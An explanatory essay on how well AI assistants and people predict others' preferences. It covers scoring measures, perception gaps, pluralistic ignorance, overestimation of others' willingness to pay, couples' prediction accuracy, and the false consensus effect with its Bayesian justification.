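# How accurately should an AI be expected to model other people's preferences?

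## What does it mean to model someone's preferences accurately?

AI assistants are programs built on language models that answer questions and increasingly act on a person's behalf, such as by writing emails, booking travel and arranging meetings. The requests they get are almost always incomplete. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon rarely adds that she hates leaving before dawn, so the assistant has to guess her preferences, and often those of other people its work affects. People make the same kind of guess about one another, and psychologists, economists and political scientists have spent decades measuring how well they do it. Their results can serve as a standard for judging AI assistants, as long as we specify what a guess is about and how to score it.

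Suppose a user asks an assistant to book dinner for herself and five colleagues. The assistant knows from its history with her that she often orders Thai food and complains about noise. All it has on the colleagues is her passing remark that they all love sushi. The assistant might try to model three things accurately: what the user wants, how preferences vary across the group, and what the six believe about each other. Perhaps four of the six would enjoy sushi, one doesn't care and one doesn't eat fish, and each of them may suppose that the rest want somewhere lively. The user's remark is some evidence of what her colleagues like, but strictly the assistant has learned only what she believes they like. An assistant that hears about other people only through its user works largely from such beliefs.

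These targets can differ completely. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes a July afternoon in Coleman, Texas, when Harvey, his wife and her parents were at home playing dominoes. It was 104 degrees. His father-in-law suggested dinner at a cafeteria in Abilene, 53 miles away, which meant driving through a dust storm without air conditioning. Harvey's wife called it a great idea, Harvey agreed so long as her mother wanted to go, and her mother said that of course she did. They got home about four hours later, exhausted, and found out that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had only suggested it in case the others were bored. An assistant that relied on what they said aloud would have concluded that all four were in favour.

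### Preferences, and beliefs about them

A preference is what a person would choose or favour between stated options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", so a user may like Thai food and still prefer ramen tonight. Preferences also depend on purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she needs warmth or a shelter. Similarly, the best restaurant for a farewell dinner may be a poor one for a quick meal before a train.

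In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. The trip to Abilene is a problem for that view because all four people chose it, though none of them had wanted to go. A defender could reply that each of them chose to humour relatives who seemed keen, but then the choice reveals very little about what they think of cafeterias. It is safer to distinguish an expressed preference, which is the answer a person gives, from the stable preference that may lie behind it.

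Sometimes a person has no stable preference to model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who knows which of five things she likes best has no need to rank the other four. If her favourite restaurant is full, she may not yet have a second choice for the assistant to predict. She might discover a clear preference when she looks at the menus, or she might be able to settle the matter either way. Some preferences may never form, such as whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Failing to predict an answer she has not yet formed differs from misreading a settled taste, but a simple accuracy score counts both as the same error.

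A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe or want, such as the user's belief that her colleagues love sushi. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, contrast it with a first-order belief, the person's own view of the matter. Researchers usually measure second-order beliefs by asking members of a group whether they agree with a statement, then asking other people to estimate what percentage of the group agreed, as Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon did in *The Perception Gap* (2019).

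Such beliefs often come from projection, which means using one's own view as evidence of what others think or want. For example, the user loves sushi, so she assumes that her colleagues do. In the simplest account that Mildenberger and Tingley discuss, people start from their own view and then adjust it for the differences they see between themselves and others, usually by too little. Even so, if the user knows nothing else about her colleagues, her own taste is relevant evidence, and Krueger (2002), in *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries*, treats projection as generally a help to accuracy and only sometimes a cause of error. Projection is also the usual explanation of the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do.

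The perception gap is the difference between the share of people who hold a view and the share people think hold it. If 70 of a firm's 100 employees want work dinners to end by nine, and the staff guess on average that 45 do, the gap is 25 percentage points. Yudkin and colleagues used the term for what American Democrats and Republicans believe about each other. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, applies it to public support for climate policy.

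That firm is also a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. If the staff had guessed 55 on average, there would still be a 15-point perception gap, but the typical employee would know which side was in the majority. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) uses the term more loosely, for any systematic misjudgement that the members of a group share about themselves. Its classroom example also fits the narrow sense. Confused students keep their hands down, and each concludes from the lack of raised hands that everyone else has understood.

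Pluralistic ignorance is a property of groups, as the review stresses, which distinguishes it from projection. Suppose half of a firm's employees like sushi and half dislike it. Those who like it think 60 percent of their colleagues do, and those who dislike it think 40 percent do. Every employee is off by 10 points in the direction of their own taste, but the average guess is exactly right. Projection can therefore be strong where there is no perception gap, though the two can also occur together.

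### How to score a guess

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of choices that a predictor gets right. If a user picks between two restaurants on 20 evenings and the assistant correctly predicts her pick on 15 of them, its hit rate is 75 percent. The hit rate can also be measured across many people who each face the same choice, but there it can make a predictor look much better than it is.

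Of the 100 employees in the earlier example, 70 want dinner to end by nine and 30 want to stay late. A predictor that predicts "by nine" for everybody is right 70 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. A second predictor uses clues about each person, such as who has small children or a long train ride, and gets 49 of the 70 early leavers and 21 of the 30 late stayers right. It also scores 70 percent. The correlation across people distinguishes the two. It is a number from −1 to 1 that shows whether people with higher predicted answers also have higher actual answers.

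| Predictor | Hit rate | Share predicted to want an early end | Error in that share | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the majority answer | 70% | 100% | 30 points | 0 |
| Uses clues about each person | 70% | 58% | 12 points | 0.37 |
| Gets the total right but the people wrong | 40% | 70% | 0 points | −0.43 |

The correlation for the majority answer is undefined because its predictions never vary. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) sets it to zero in such cases, which seems sensible. The majority answer is a baseline, a simple predictor that a model has to beat before its score means much. The predictor in the last row has the opposite problem. It labels 40 of the early leavers and all 30 late stayers as wanting an early end, so it gets the group's split exactly right. That is all someone choosing one closing time for the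 whole firm needs, but the predictor would be worse than useless for planning any one person's evening.

For groups, the natural measure is the average error in percentage points. Suppose the true shares on three questions are 70, 20 and 55 percent, and the estimates are 60, 35 and 50. The errors are 10, 15 and 5 points, which average 10. With their signs included, they are −10, +15 and −5, which average zero. The unsigned average measures the size of the errors, and the signed average shows whether they lean in one direction.

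Many surveys ask for ratings, where a guess can be close without being right. Peng and colleagues measure accuracy by dividing the average distance between the predicted and actual answers by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess of 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. They illustrate what this measure leaves out with two people whose true ratings are 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both scores the same as predicting 3 and 5, because every guess is one step off, but only the second pair of predictions identifies who gave the higher rating.

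Uninformed guesses can also get high scores of this kind. If people's answers are spread evenly over a slider from 0 to 100, someone who always guesses 50 is off by 25 on average and scores 0.75.

Correlations need a similar check, because researchers compute them in two ways. A correlation across questions measures how well the predictor identifies which items one person rates high and which low. Nearly everyone rates good food above slow service, so a predictor can do well on that test by using the same profile for everyone. A correlation across people measures how well it distinguishes people by their answers to a single question, such as those who would love karaoke from those who would dread it, and is the harder test of whether a model captures individual preferences.

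Calibration concerns the confidence attached to a guess. Under the standard definition, given in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, about 30 percent of the events she rates 30 percent likely happen in the long run. A calibrated assistant that is 80 percent sure of each of 50 restaurant choices should please its user about 40 times. Calibration does not require much knowledge. If 70 percent of a firm's employees want to leave by nine, a predictor that gives every employee a 70 percent chance of wanting to is perfectly calibrated for that firm, even though it cannot tell one employee from another. If it claimed 95 percent, it would be overconfident by 25 points. An assistant needs calibration to recognize which of its guesses are likely to fail, so that it can decide when to check with someone first.

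All of these scores depend on having a right answer to compare with. For a country's racial make-up, Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, can take the right answer from a census. For opinions, it is whatever the relevant population reports when asked. These expressed preferences are noisy, which limits how well any predictor can score. Bursztyn and Yang allow for noise by counting a belief as correct if it falls within half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) of the truth.

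It also matters whether the AI is asked to estimate a group's average preference or the share of people who hold each preference. If half a group rates its taste for chilli 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7, an assistant could estimate the mean of 4 perfectly and order everything medium, which nobody in the group would like.

### Inheriting, amplifying and correcting people's errors

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people are sometimes wrong about each other. Three numbers describe what a model does with such an error: the true share *t*, people's average estimate *h*, and the model's estimate *m*. People's error is *h* − *t* and the model's is *m* − *t*. When both have the same sign, the model inherits people's error if its own is about as large, amplifies it if larger, and corrects it if clearly smaller. Dividing the model's error by people's error gives a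 single scale, where 1 means the model is exactly as wrong as people are.

With *t* = 70 and *h* = 45, as in the firm with the late dinners, three possible estimates come out like this:

| Model's estimate *m* | Error about what people want | Model's error divided by people's | Description | Error about what people think others want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −25 | 1.0 | inherits | 0 |
| 35 | −35 | 1.4 | amplifies | −10 |
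| 65 | −5 | 0.2 | corrects | +20 |

An estimate of 80 would fit none of these descriptions because it overshoots the truth. The scheme is also unhelpful when people are already nearly right. If *h* were 69, an estimate of 67 would count as tripling people's error, even though the error would still be too small to matter.

"Inherit" describes the numbers and doesn't imply a cause. A model might answer 45 because its training text is full of people who assume that their colleagues love a long night out. But a model that answered 50 to every question would be 20 points too low here, compared with people's 25, and would look much as if it had learned the same false belief. On another question, with a true share of 40 and an average guess of 60, the same answer of 50 would look like a correction. Researchers need many questions, with true shares both high and low, to distinguish a misperception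 learned from people from a habit of answering near the middle.

The last column of the table is easy to overlook. If someone asks what the employees want, 70 is the right answer and 45 is far off. If someone asks what the employees think their colleagues want, 45 is right, and the model that "corrected" the error is 20 points off. An assistant may need both numbers for the same dinner. It needs the 70 to choose the closing time and both numbers to word the invitation. Many of the people who would welcome an early finish expect their colleagues to object, so a line saying that most of the staff prefer one would be news to them. A prompt such as "How do people here feel about late dinners?" could refer to either number, so anyone who tests a model on questions like this has to word them to allow only one reading.

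## How well do people judge what others think and want?

The firm with the late dinners is made up, but gaps as large as its 25 points are common in real surveys. The broadest evidence comes from the economists Bursztyn and Yang, who collected 81 papers in which researchers asked people what they believed about others. The papers cover 434 beliefs, with just over a million observations. Some beliefs concern facts, such as how many immigrants live in a country. Others concern opinions and habits, such as what Saudi men think about women working outside the home, how often male students wash their hands, or what politicians' voters want.

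### Whole populations

Even when any guess within half a standard deviation of the truth counted as correct, a majority of respondents was right on only 20 percent of these beliefs. On more than 30 percent of them, over three-quarters of respondents were wrong. On some questions, this leeway makes people look more accurate than they are. Incomes vary so much that half a standard deviation covers a huge range, and nearly everyone who guesses at them counts as correct.

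People's errors about others also tend to go in one direction. Random errors would fall about equally above and below the truth, but Bursztyn and Yang found such a balance only about 10 percent of the time. In almost half of cases, the more common error outnumbered the other by more than 2.5 to one. Americans who overestimate the share of immigrants in their country outnumber those who underestimate it by more than 11 to one, and in Europe the ratio is about three to one. Averaging many guesses reduces random error but doesn't remove a shared bias, and a language model that has learned from many people's guesses in their writing could have the same problem.

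People tend to judge their own group more accurately than other groups. In more than half of the comparisons Bursztyn and Yang could make, more respondents were right about their own group than about the other one. But the comparisons come from only eight papers, and many of them concern what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other.

None of this gives an error rate for everyday guesses. Bursztyn and Yang did not limit their review to papers that found a misperception, but they think the published literature probably favours such papers. Researchers also rarely test easy guesses, such as whether people know that others like being paid on time. The published research therefore probably understates how well people make the easy guesses that are much of an assistant's work.

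People underestimate how many others in their country would contribute to climate action. The Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69 percent were willing, but that people believed only 43 percent were. The gap was 26 points, or 28.7 in the paper's own calculation, which counts every country equally. It was 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea. Since most people were willing and the average guess was below half, this is pluralistic ignorance in the narrow sense.

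### Are the gaps real?

The error could lie in the 69 percent rather than in the guesses. Someone who would never hand over the money may still say yes to an interviewer to sound willing. Bursztyn and Yang accept that where stigma or the wish to look good is strong, people's answers about others may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. Studies that checked whether people shaded their answers in this way had mixed results. It was not a primary concern in research on protest in Hong Kong or on women's work in Saudi Arabia, but it did matter for social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

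Insincere answers could explain the whole climate gap only if nearly four in ten of the people who said yes did not mean it. That would bring the true share down from 69 percent to the average guess of 43 percent. The answers do have some connection with behaviour. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than people who said they would not. The true share may well be lower than 69 percent, but if a fifth of the people who said yes did not mean it, the true share would be about 55 percent and the average guess would still be 12 points too low.

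Careless answering can also create an apparent gap. Respondents who put down something near 50 without thinking, like a model that answers 50 to every question, would produce a gap of about 19 points here. But they couldn't produce an average of 43, which is on the far side of 50 from the truth. Bursztyn and Yang also looked for this habit across the papers they reviewed. If it were behind the errors, people should look most accurate on questions where the truth is near the middle, and they don't. Paying people for accurate guesses made no systematic difference, and neither did asking for percentages rather than absolute amounts. Carelessness probably inflates some gaps, but it doesn't explain why there are so many.

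### What strangers would pay and enjoy

Although people underestimate how much others will give to fight climate change, they overestimate how much others will pay for consumer goods. Frederick (2012) called this overestimation a widespread bias in *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay*. The average overestimate was 40 percent, according to a phys.org report on the work, *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay for* (2011). If the typical buyer would pay $20 for a mug, people would guess $28 on average. The bias held among undergraduates, MBA students, a broadly representative online sample of Americans, and summer picnickers in Boston.

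In 12 studies with 17,594 participants, Jung, Moon and Nelson (2020), in *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others*, found that people overestimate how strongly others like or dislike things, as well as how much they would pay. Young (2020), in *We consistently overestimate how much other people will enjoy or pay for*, describes many of the items. Participants thought that other people would pay more than they themselves would for a cinema ticket, enjoy a treadmill or a return flight to Paris more, and wait longer to see the latest Star Wars film. They also thought that others would suffer more than they themselves would from a night without sleep, or from eating three large jalapeño peppers with nothing to drink, and would pay more to avoid these experiences.

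Any one participant might really be harder to please than most people. But when nearly identical groups describe themselves as lukewarm and one another as keen, some of them must be mistaken, because they can't all be harder to please than each other.

According to Jung and colleagues, people make this mistake because they overlook drawbacks when they think about other people's preferences. People thinking about their own beach holiday remember the sunburn and boredom as well as the sea, but when they think about someone else's, they rely on a "core representation", which is roughly whether the thing is good or bad. If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink when there are no drawbacks to forget, and Young reports that it vanished for winning $500. It also shrank or disappeared when researchers prompted participants to consider the full range of other people's preferences, which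 suggests that people know more about how preferences vary than they normally use.

Jung and colleagues found that people's guesses about others are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone would pay $10 for a concert and expects to enjoy it at 6 out of 10. If she is told that a stranger would also pay $10, she predicts that he will enjoy it more than she will, say at 7. If she is told instead that he would enjoy it at 6, she predicts that he would pay more than she would, say $12. Her first guess implies that the stranger gets more enjoyment per dollar than she does, while her second implies that he gets less.

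A rival explanation is that people think others are richer than themselves. In the studies reported in *Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?*, participants on average thought other participants had more money than they did, and those who believed this more strongly overestimated what others would pay by more. A further study indicated that the belief about income causes the overestimate. The link also held with a real financial transaction, and rewards for accuracy did not affect it.

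Wealth can't explain why people expect a stranger to suffer more from jalapeños. But the bias Frederick found disappeared when people valued goods in something other than money, such as how many pencils they would sharpen to get one. That is hard to reconcile with Jung and colleagues' finding that participants overestimated how long others would wait, since waiting doesn't involve money either. The bias probably has more than one cause, and all of them can affect guesses about prices.

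### People who know each other well

Knowing someone should help, and it does, though by less than couples think. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, recruited couples who had been together for 11 years on average. Some participants predicted how their partner would answer 21 opinion statements on a 7-point scale, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Others did the same for a stranger they had just met in a short introductory conversation. Participants who could use any strategy they liked got these results:

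| | Predicting a partner | Predicting a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches out of 21 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Exact matches they believed they had | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| Average error, in steps on the scale | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Picking numbers at random would give three exact matches. Compared with people who had only had a short conversation, people who had been together for eleven years made about one more exact match, and mistakenly believed they had made about four more on top of that.

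Counting only exact matches is harsh because near misses get no credit. But even on Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure, which gives credit for near misses, partners score only 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the strangers. Responses to the statements are also hard to predict because Hoch, the researcher who selected them, wanted them to be unrelated to each other. For example, knowing that your husband has old-fashioned tastes is little help in predicting whether he would like to spend a year in Paris.

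Other couples did better. In two more experiments, the correlation was about 0.5 for nearly the same statements, and 0.64 and 0.68 for everyday activities such as bowling, visiting family and doing the dishes. Those are correlations across questions, though, so a predictor can raise them just by knowing that few people enjoy doing the dishes. Couples were also just as overconfident as before. They believed they had matched around 60 percent of their partner's 37 answers about activities, but they had matched about a third.

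Medical surrogates, who decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, do better, with about 68 percent accuracy. But they are usually predicting whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other more accurately by giving their own answers. In Eyal and colleagues' last experiment, people did better than that. The partners' own opinions were 1.77 steps apart on average, while predictions by people with no special instructions were off by 1.46, so these people did know something about their partners beyond what the two had in common.

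### What makes people more accurate

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes. When Eyal and colleagues described their tests to 336 people online, about two-thirds expected this to improve accuracy. The tests themselves ranged from reading emotions in faces and spotting fake smiles to predicting a partner's opinions. Over all 25 experiments, people who followed the advice were slightly less accurate than people who received no such instruction, with an effect size of −0.23. (An effect size of this kind is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

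The harm was not consistent across tests. In the experiments on partners and new acquaintances, two of the three measures of accuracy showed no significant change. There is no sign that imagining another person's view helps people guess it, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that it makes them worse. The instruction did make people less self-centred on a test designed to measure that, though the view they imagined in place of their own seems to have been no closer to the truth.

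Asking people what they think works far better. In the final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements. Some used whatever strategy they thought best, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. Two of the groups could ask about only half of the statements.

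| What the predictor did first | Average error, in steps | Correlation across questions | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches they believed they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

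Compared with doing nothing in particular, asking about everything had an effect size of 1.50 on exact matches, 1.85 on average error and 2.28 on the correlation. These effects are very large for psychology, but the estimates are rough because each group had only about 20 couples. Some of the gain may also come from people changing their minds as they talked, since couples who discussed every statement ended up with more similar opinions than those who discussed none.

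Asking also has limits. People who asked about half the statements improved on that half but were no better than anyone else on the rest. This was almost inevitable because Hoch's statements were unrelated. Noise and crowds are related, so a user's answer about noise probably helps an assistant predict how she feels about crowds. Even people who had just heard every opinion matched fewer than half of the answers exactly, because they still had to convert replies like "I suppose so" into numbers.

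Surprisingly, the people who asked hardly noticed the difference, and they were not reliably more confident than people who had only imagined. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read minds, likewise suggests that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. Someone's confidence in her guess about a friend is therefore weak evidence that an assistant should adopt that guess.

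Researchers can try to correct people's beliefs about others by telling them what a survey found. Bursztyn and Yang report that such treatments moved beliefs in the intended direction in every paper but one. In about 40 percent of the studies, beliefs moved at least halfway to the truth, and in none did they overshoot it. Behaviour is harder to change. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang estimate the share of people not already doing something who started because of the treatment. That share was above 10 percent in about a third of the studies, but the vast majority of those measured behaviour straight after the treatment. Effects measured later were often close to zero. On climate, Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on corrections mixed and add that corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large.

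### Which way people err

In most of these errors, people overestimate how similar others are to themselves, how extreme others are, or how selfish they are. A language model could learn any of these three tendencies from human text, and each would cause problems in different situations.

In most of the 17 papers that allowed the comparison, Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own attitudes and behaviour correlated with what they believed about others. For example, the correlation between whether students gave to a charitable fund and how many other students they thought had given was 0.38. This isn't necessarily an error, because one's own view is some evidence of what others think. *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* shows a clearer error. Its participants did a tedious task, and some of them predicted how willing others would be to continue for extra pay. The more tired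 the predictors were, the more their tiredness distorted their predictions, though it had no bearing on how a stranger felt. The distortion was even larger than in predictions about their own future willingness. With rival groups the error reverses, and people assume their opponents are their opposites. A model that made the projection error would assume that everyone shares the tastes of the people who wrote most of its training text, and would serve users worst when they least resemble those writers.

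A model that exaggerated people's preferences would instead assume that a user who likes Thai food loves it. It would predict ratings too near the ends of the scale and budgets that are too high. If it had learned the error that Jung and colleagues describe, it should exaggerate less for things with no drawbacks, such as a cash prize, which would be easy to test.

The climate gap is the best-documented case of people overestimating how selfish others are. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes another. Jareef Martuza, who studies moral decisions, gave hundreds of people the chance to lie for a bonus and asked them what percentage of others would cheat. Their guesses were consistently too high, though he had expected them to be about right on average. Participants did not overestimate how others would feel about winning $500,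 so the error can't easily be explained just by people exaggerating how much others want money. An assistant that made the same mistake would expect too few volunteers for a school fair, or tell a user to get everything in writing from colleagues who would have kept their word.

The same model could easily overestimate what people would spend on headphones and underestimate what they would give to a flood appeal. If a test averaged these positive and negative errors, they might almost cancel out and make the model look accurate.

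## When is it a mistake to assume that others think as you do?

Of these three tendencies, overestimating how similar others are to oneself is the hardest to call a mistake, because one's own view is some evidence of what others think. Psychologists described this tendency as a bias in 1977, but a statistical argument in 1989 showed that much of it could be sound reasoning. That left open how much weight to give one's own view.

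### The experiments that named the effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In the first, you praise a supermarket to a man outside it, who then reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so that the shop can use the film in a TV commercial. In the second, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three that share a grade. In the third, a driver caught speeding gets a ticket with the correct speed but the wrong weather, time and place, and she can either pay $20 by mail or contest the charge in court. The fourth concerns a referendum on reviving the space programme. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

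Imaginary choices might not reflect what people would really do, so the researchers also put 80 students in a real situation. They asked each of them to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still get their course credit. In both experiments, the researchers compared the estimates of people who had made a choice with the estimates of people who had rejected it:

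| Choice | Share who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who didn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 points |
| Write the paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 points |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 points |
| Cut back the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 points |
| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 points |

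Both groups were estimating the same number, so when their averages differ, at least one group must be wrong. The consensus is false in that sense. With the sandwich board, the students who agreed to wear it were almost exactly right on average, while those who refused were 27 points too low.

People can show the effect even when they underestimate how common their own choice is. Students who wanted to write alone were in the majority and underestimated its size by about 13 points, but students who preferred teams gave an even lower estimate. As Ross and colleagues point out, a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he finds it less odd than they do.

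Another 80 students described themselves on a list of traits, tastes and habits and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did. Those who preferred brown bread to white guessed that 52.5 percent of students did too, while those who preferred white guessed that 37.4 percent preferred brown. Everyday activities, such as playing tennis and watching television, were the only group of items with no significant differences. Students can see how often their friends play tennis, which may be why they relied less on their own habits when estimating.

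People also drew stronger conclusions about the character of those who chose differently. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board thought that wearing it revealed more about a person than refusing did, while those who agreed to wear it saw little difference. So when a user tells an assistant that a colleague is "difficult", the assistant may have learned mainly that the colleague makes different choices from the user.

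Later work confirmed the gap. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies in 1985 and found a moderate effect. It tended to be larger when people judged only a few choices and estimated other people's choices before stating their own. If people were inflating their estimates to make a choice they had already stated look normal, the effect should have been larger when they stated their choice first. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published studies, each with about half of a pool of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. The false consensus effect was one of the findings that replicated.

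Some of the gap arises because people interpret the same question differently. A student who imagines a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket will expect to sign and expect others to sign too, while one who imagines a pushy salesman will expect everyone to refuse. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects on items that left more room for interpretation. Estimates also depend on how a question groups the alternatives. Someone who loves sushi might guess that 50 percent of her colleagues would choose it over "something else", but give a lower figure if the question lists Italian, Indian and Mexican food separately. *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016) found that projection fell substantially when the question listed the less-liked options separately. An assistant could reduce the distortion by naming the alternatives when it asks its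 user what her colleagues would like.

### Why a sample of one is evidence

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that the two groups in these experiments had different information, because each student knew their own answer and students in the other group did not know it. If common choices are more likely to be observed than rare ones, a single observed choice is evidence about the population, even when it is one's own. Dawes (1999) noted that researchers call this inference a false consensus effect only when the observation is about oneself.

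The size of the justified gap follows from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose a new employee has no idea what share *p* of the staff likes sushi, so every value from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and under it her best estimate is 50 percent. She then treats herself as a randomly chosen member of staff and notes that she likes sushi. A firm where 90 percent like it is nine times as likely to yield a sushi lover as one where 10 percent do, so high values of *p* become more plausible in proportion. The weight on each value changes from 1 to 2*p*, and the new average is

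∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

For someone who dislikes sushi, the weight becomes 2(1 − *p*), and the average is 1/3. An employee who likes sushi and one who dislikes it therefore end up 33 points apart, even though both reason perfectly from the same starting point. At least one of their estimates for the firm must be wrong.

They could close the gap by ignoring their own tastes and both saying 50 percent, but this would make them less accurate. If every share is equally likely, someone who always says 50 has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 29 points. Using one's own answer reduces that to 24. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so assuming that others agree with them makes them more accurate on average, though it makes people with unusual tastes less accurate. In a firm where 70 percent like sushi, people who guess that a random colleague shares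 their taste will be right 70 percent of the time if they like it and 30 percent if they don't, which averages 58 percent across the staff.

Other people's answers count in the same way. After *n* answers, of which *k* are yes, the best estimate under a uniform prior is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Someone who knows *n* other people's answers and adds her own has *n* + 1 in all, so her estimate is (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if she says yes and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if she says no. The justified gap between the two is

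1/(*n* + 3).

That is 33 points with no other answers, 25 with one, 17 with three, 4 with 20 and 1 with 100.

By this standard, the students of 1977 don't look very biased. The average gap across the four stories was 17 points, which would be right for someone who knew roughly as much about her peers as she could learn from three people's answers. Stanford students probably knew more than that about how their classmates felt about term papers. But few of them had probably ever watched anyone decide whether to wear a sandwich board, and the gap for that story was 29 points, still below 33.

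The figure of 33 depends on the uniform prior, though, and other priors can justify a larger gap. Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* uses a simpler model with two equally likely states. Suppose that either 80 percent of the staff like sushi or only 20 percent do. A sushi lover should then give the first possibility odds of four to one and expect 68 percent of her colleagues to share her taste, while someone who dislikes sushi should expect 32 percent to like it. The gap is 36 points, and it would be 64 if the possible shares were 90 and 10 percent. If people know that opinion is usually split about evenly, the justified gap is much smaller. A gap between two groups is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers know what those groups had reason to believe beforehand.

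Vanberg extends the reasoning to what people think others believe about them. With shares of 80 and 20, the sushi lover should think that her colleagues give her, on average, a 56 percent chance of liking sushi, although none of them has asked her. Someone who dislikes sushi should put that figure at 44 percent.

### What people do when they know more

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, looked for a bias that this argument would not justify. In one of their three experiments, 97 students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people would agree. A computer then showed them the answer of one other person, supposedly picked at random. A student who agrees and sees a disagreement has the same evidence as a student who disagrees and sees an agreement, namely one yes and one no. If they started with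 the same information, they should now give the same estimate. But the first group's estimates averaged 59 percent and the second group's 47 percent. Overall, a student's own answer moved the estimate by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10.

The students readily saw this tendency in someone else. They expected a person who agreed with the statement to give an estimate about 17 points higher than a person who disagreed. But after recognizing the tendency in others, they left their own estimates almost unchanged.

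In another experiment, 222 students read about the original sandwich-board study and estimated how many participants had agreed. They then gave new estimates on the supposition that they had heard from one participant who agreed, then from three, and finally from 20, all of whom had agreed. The table compares the gap between students who would and would not have worn the board themselves with the gap that Dawes's argument allows:

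| Others who agreed | Justified estimate, would wear it | Justified estimate, would refuse | Justified gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points | 19.8 points |
| 3 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 16.6 points |
| 20 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 4.3 points | 14.9 points |

(Krueger and Clement put the last justified gap at 4.55 points, because they compare 19 and 20 agreements out of 20 instead of adding the student as a twenty-first person.)

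The students gave their own view less weight than was justified when they knew nothing else, about the right weight after seeing three other people's answers, and more than three times too much after seeing 20. The observed gap hardly changed, although the justified gap shrank to about an eighth of its original size. A gap of 15 points would be justified for someone who had heard from about four people.

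The students made an even larger error by giving too little weight to other people's choices. After learning that all 20 people in the story had agreed to wear the board, students who would have worn it estimated that 67 percent had agreed overall, and students who would have refused estimated 52 percent. Both estimates should have been above 90. Some of this caution isn't specific to opinions. When 97 other students imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn of unknown composition, they guessed that 84 percent of the chips were blue, while the formula gives 95. The students may also have doubted that the 20 people in the story were a fair sample. But a firm belief that few people would wear such a board doesn't justify the gap between the two groups' estimates, because the more people think they know about a population, the less their own choice should affect their estimate.

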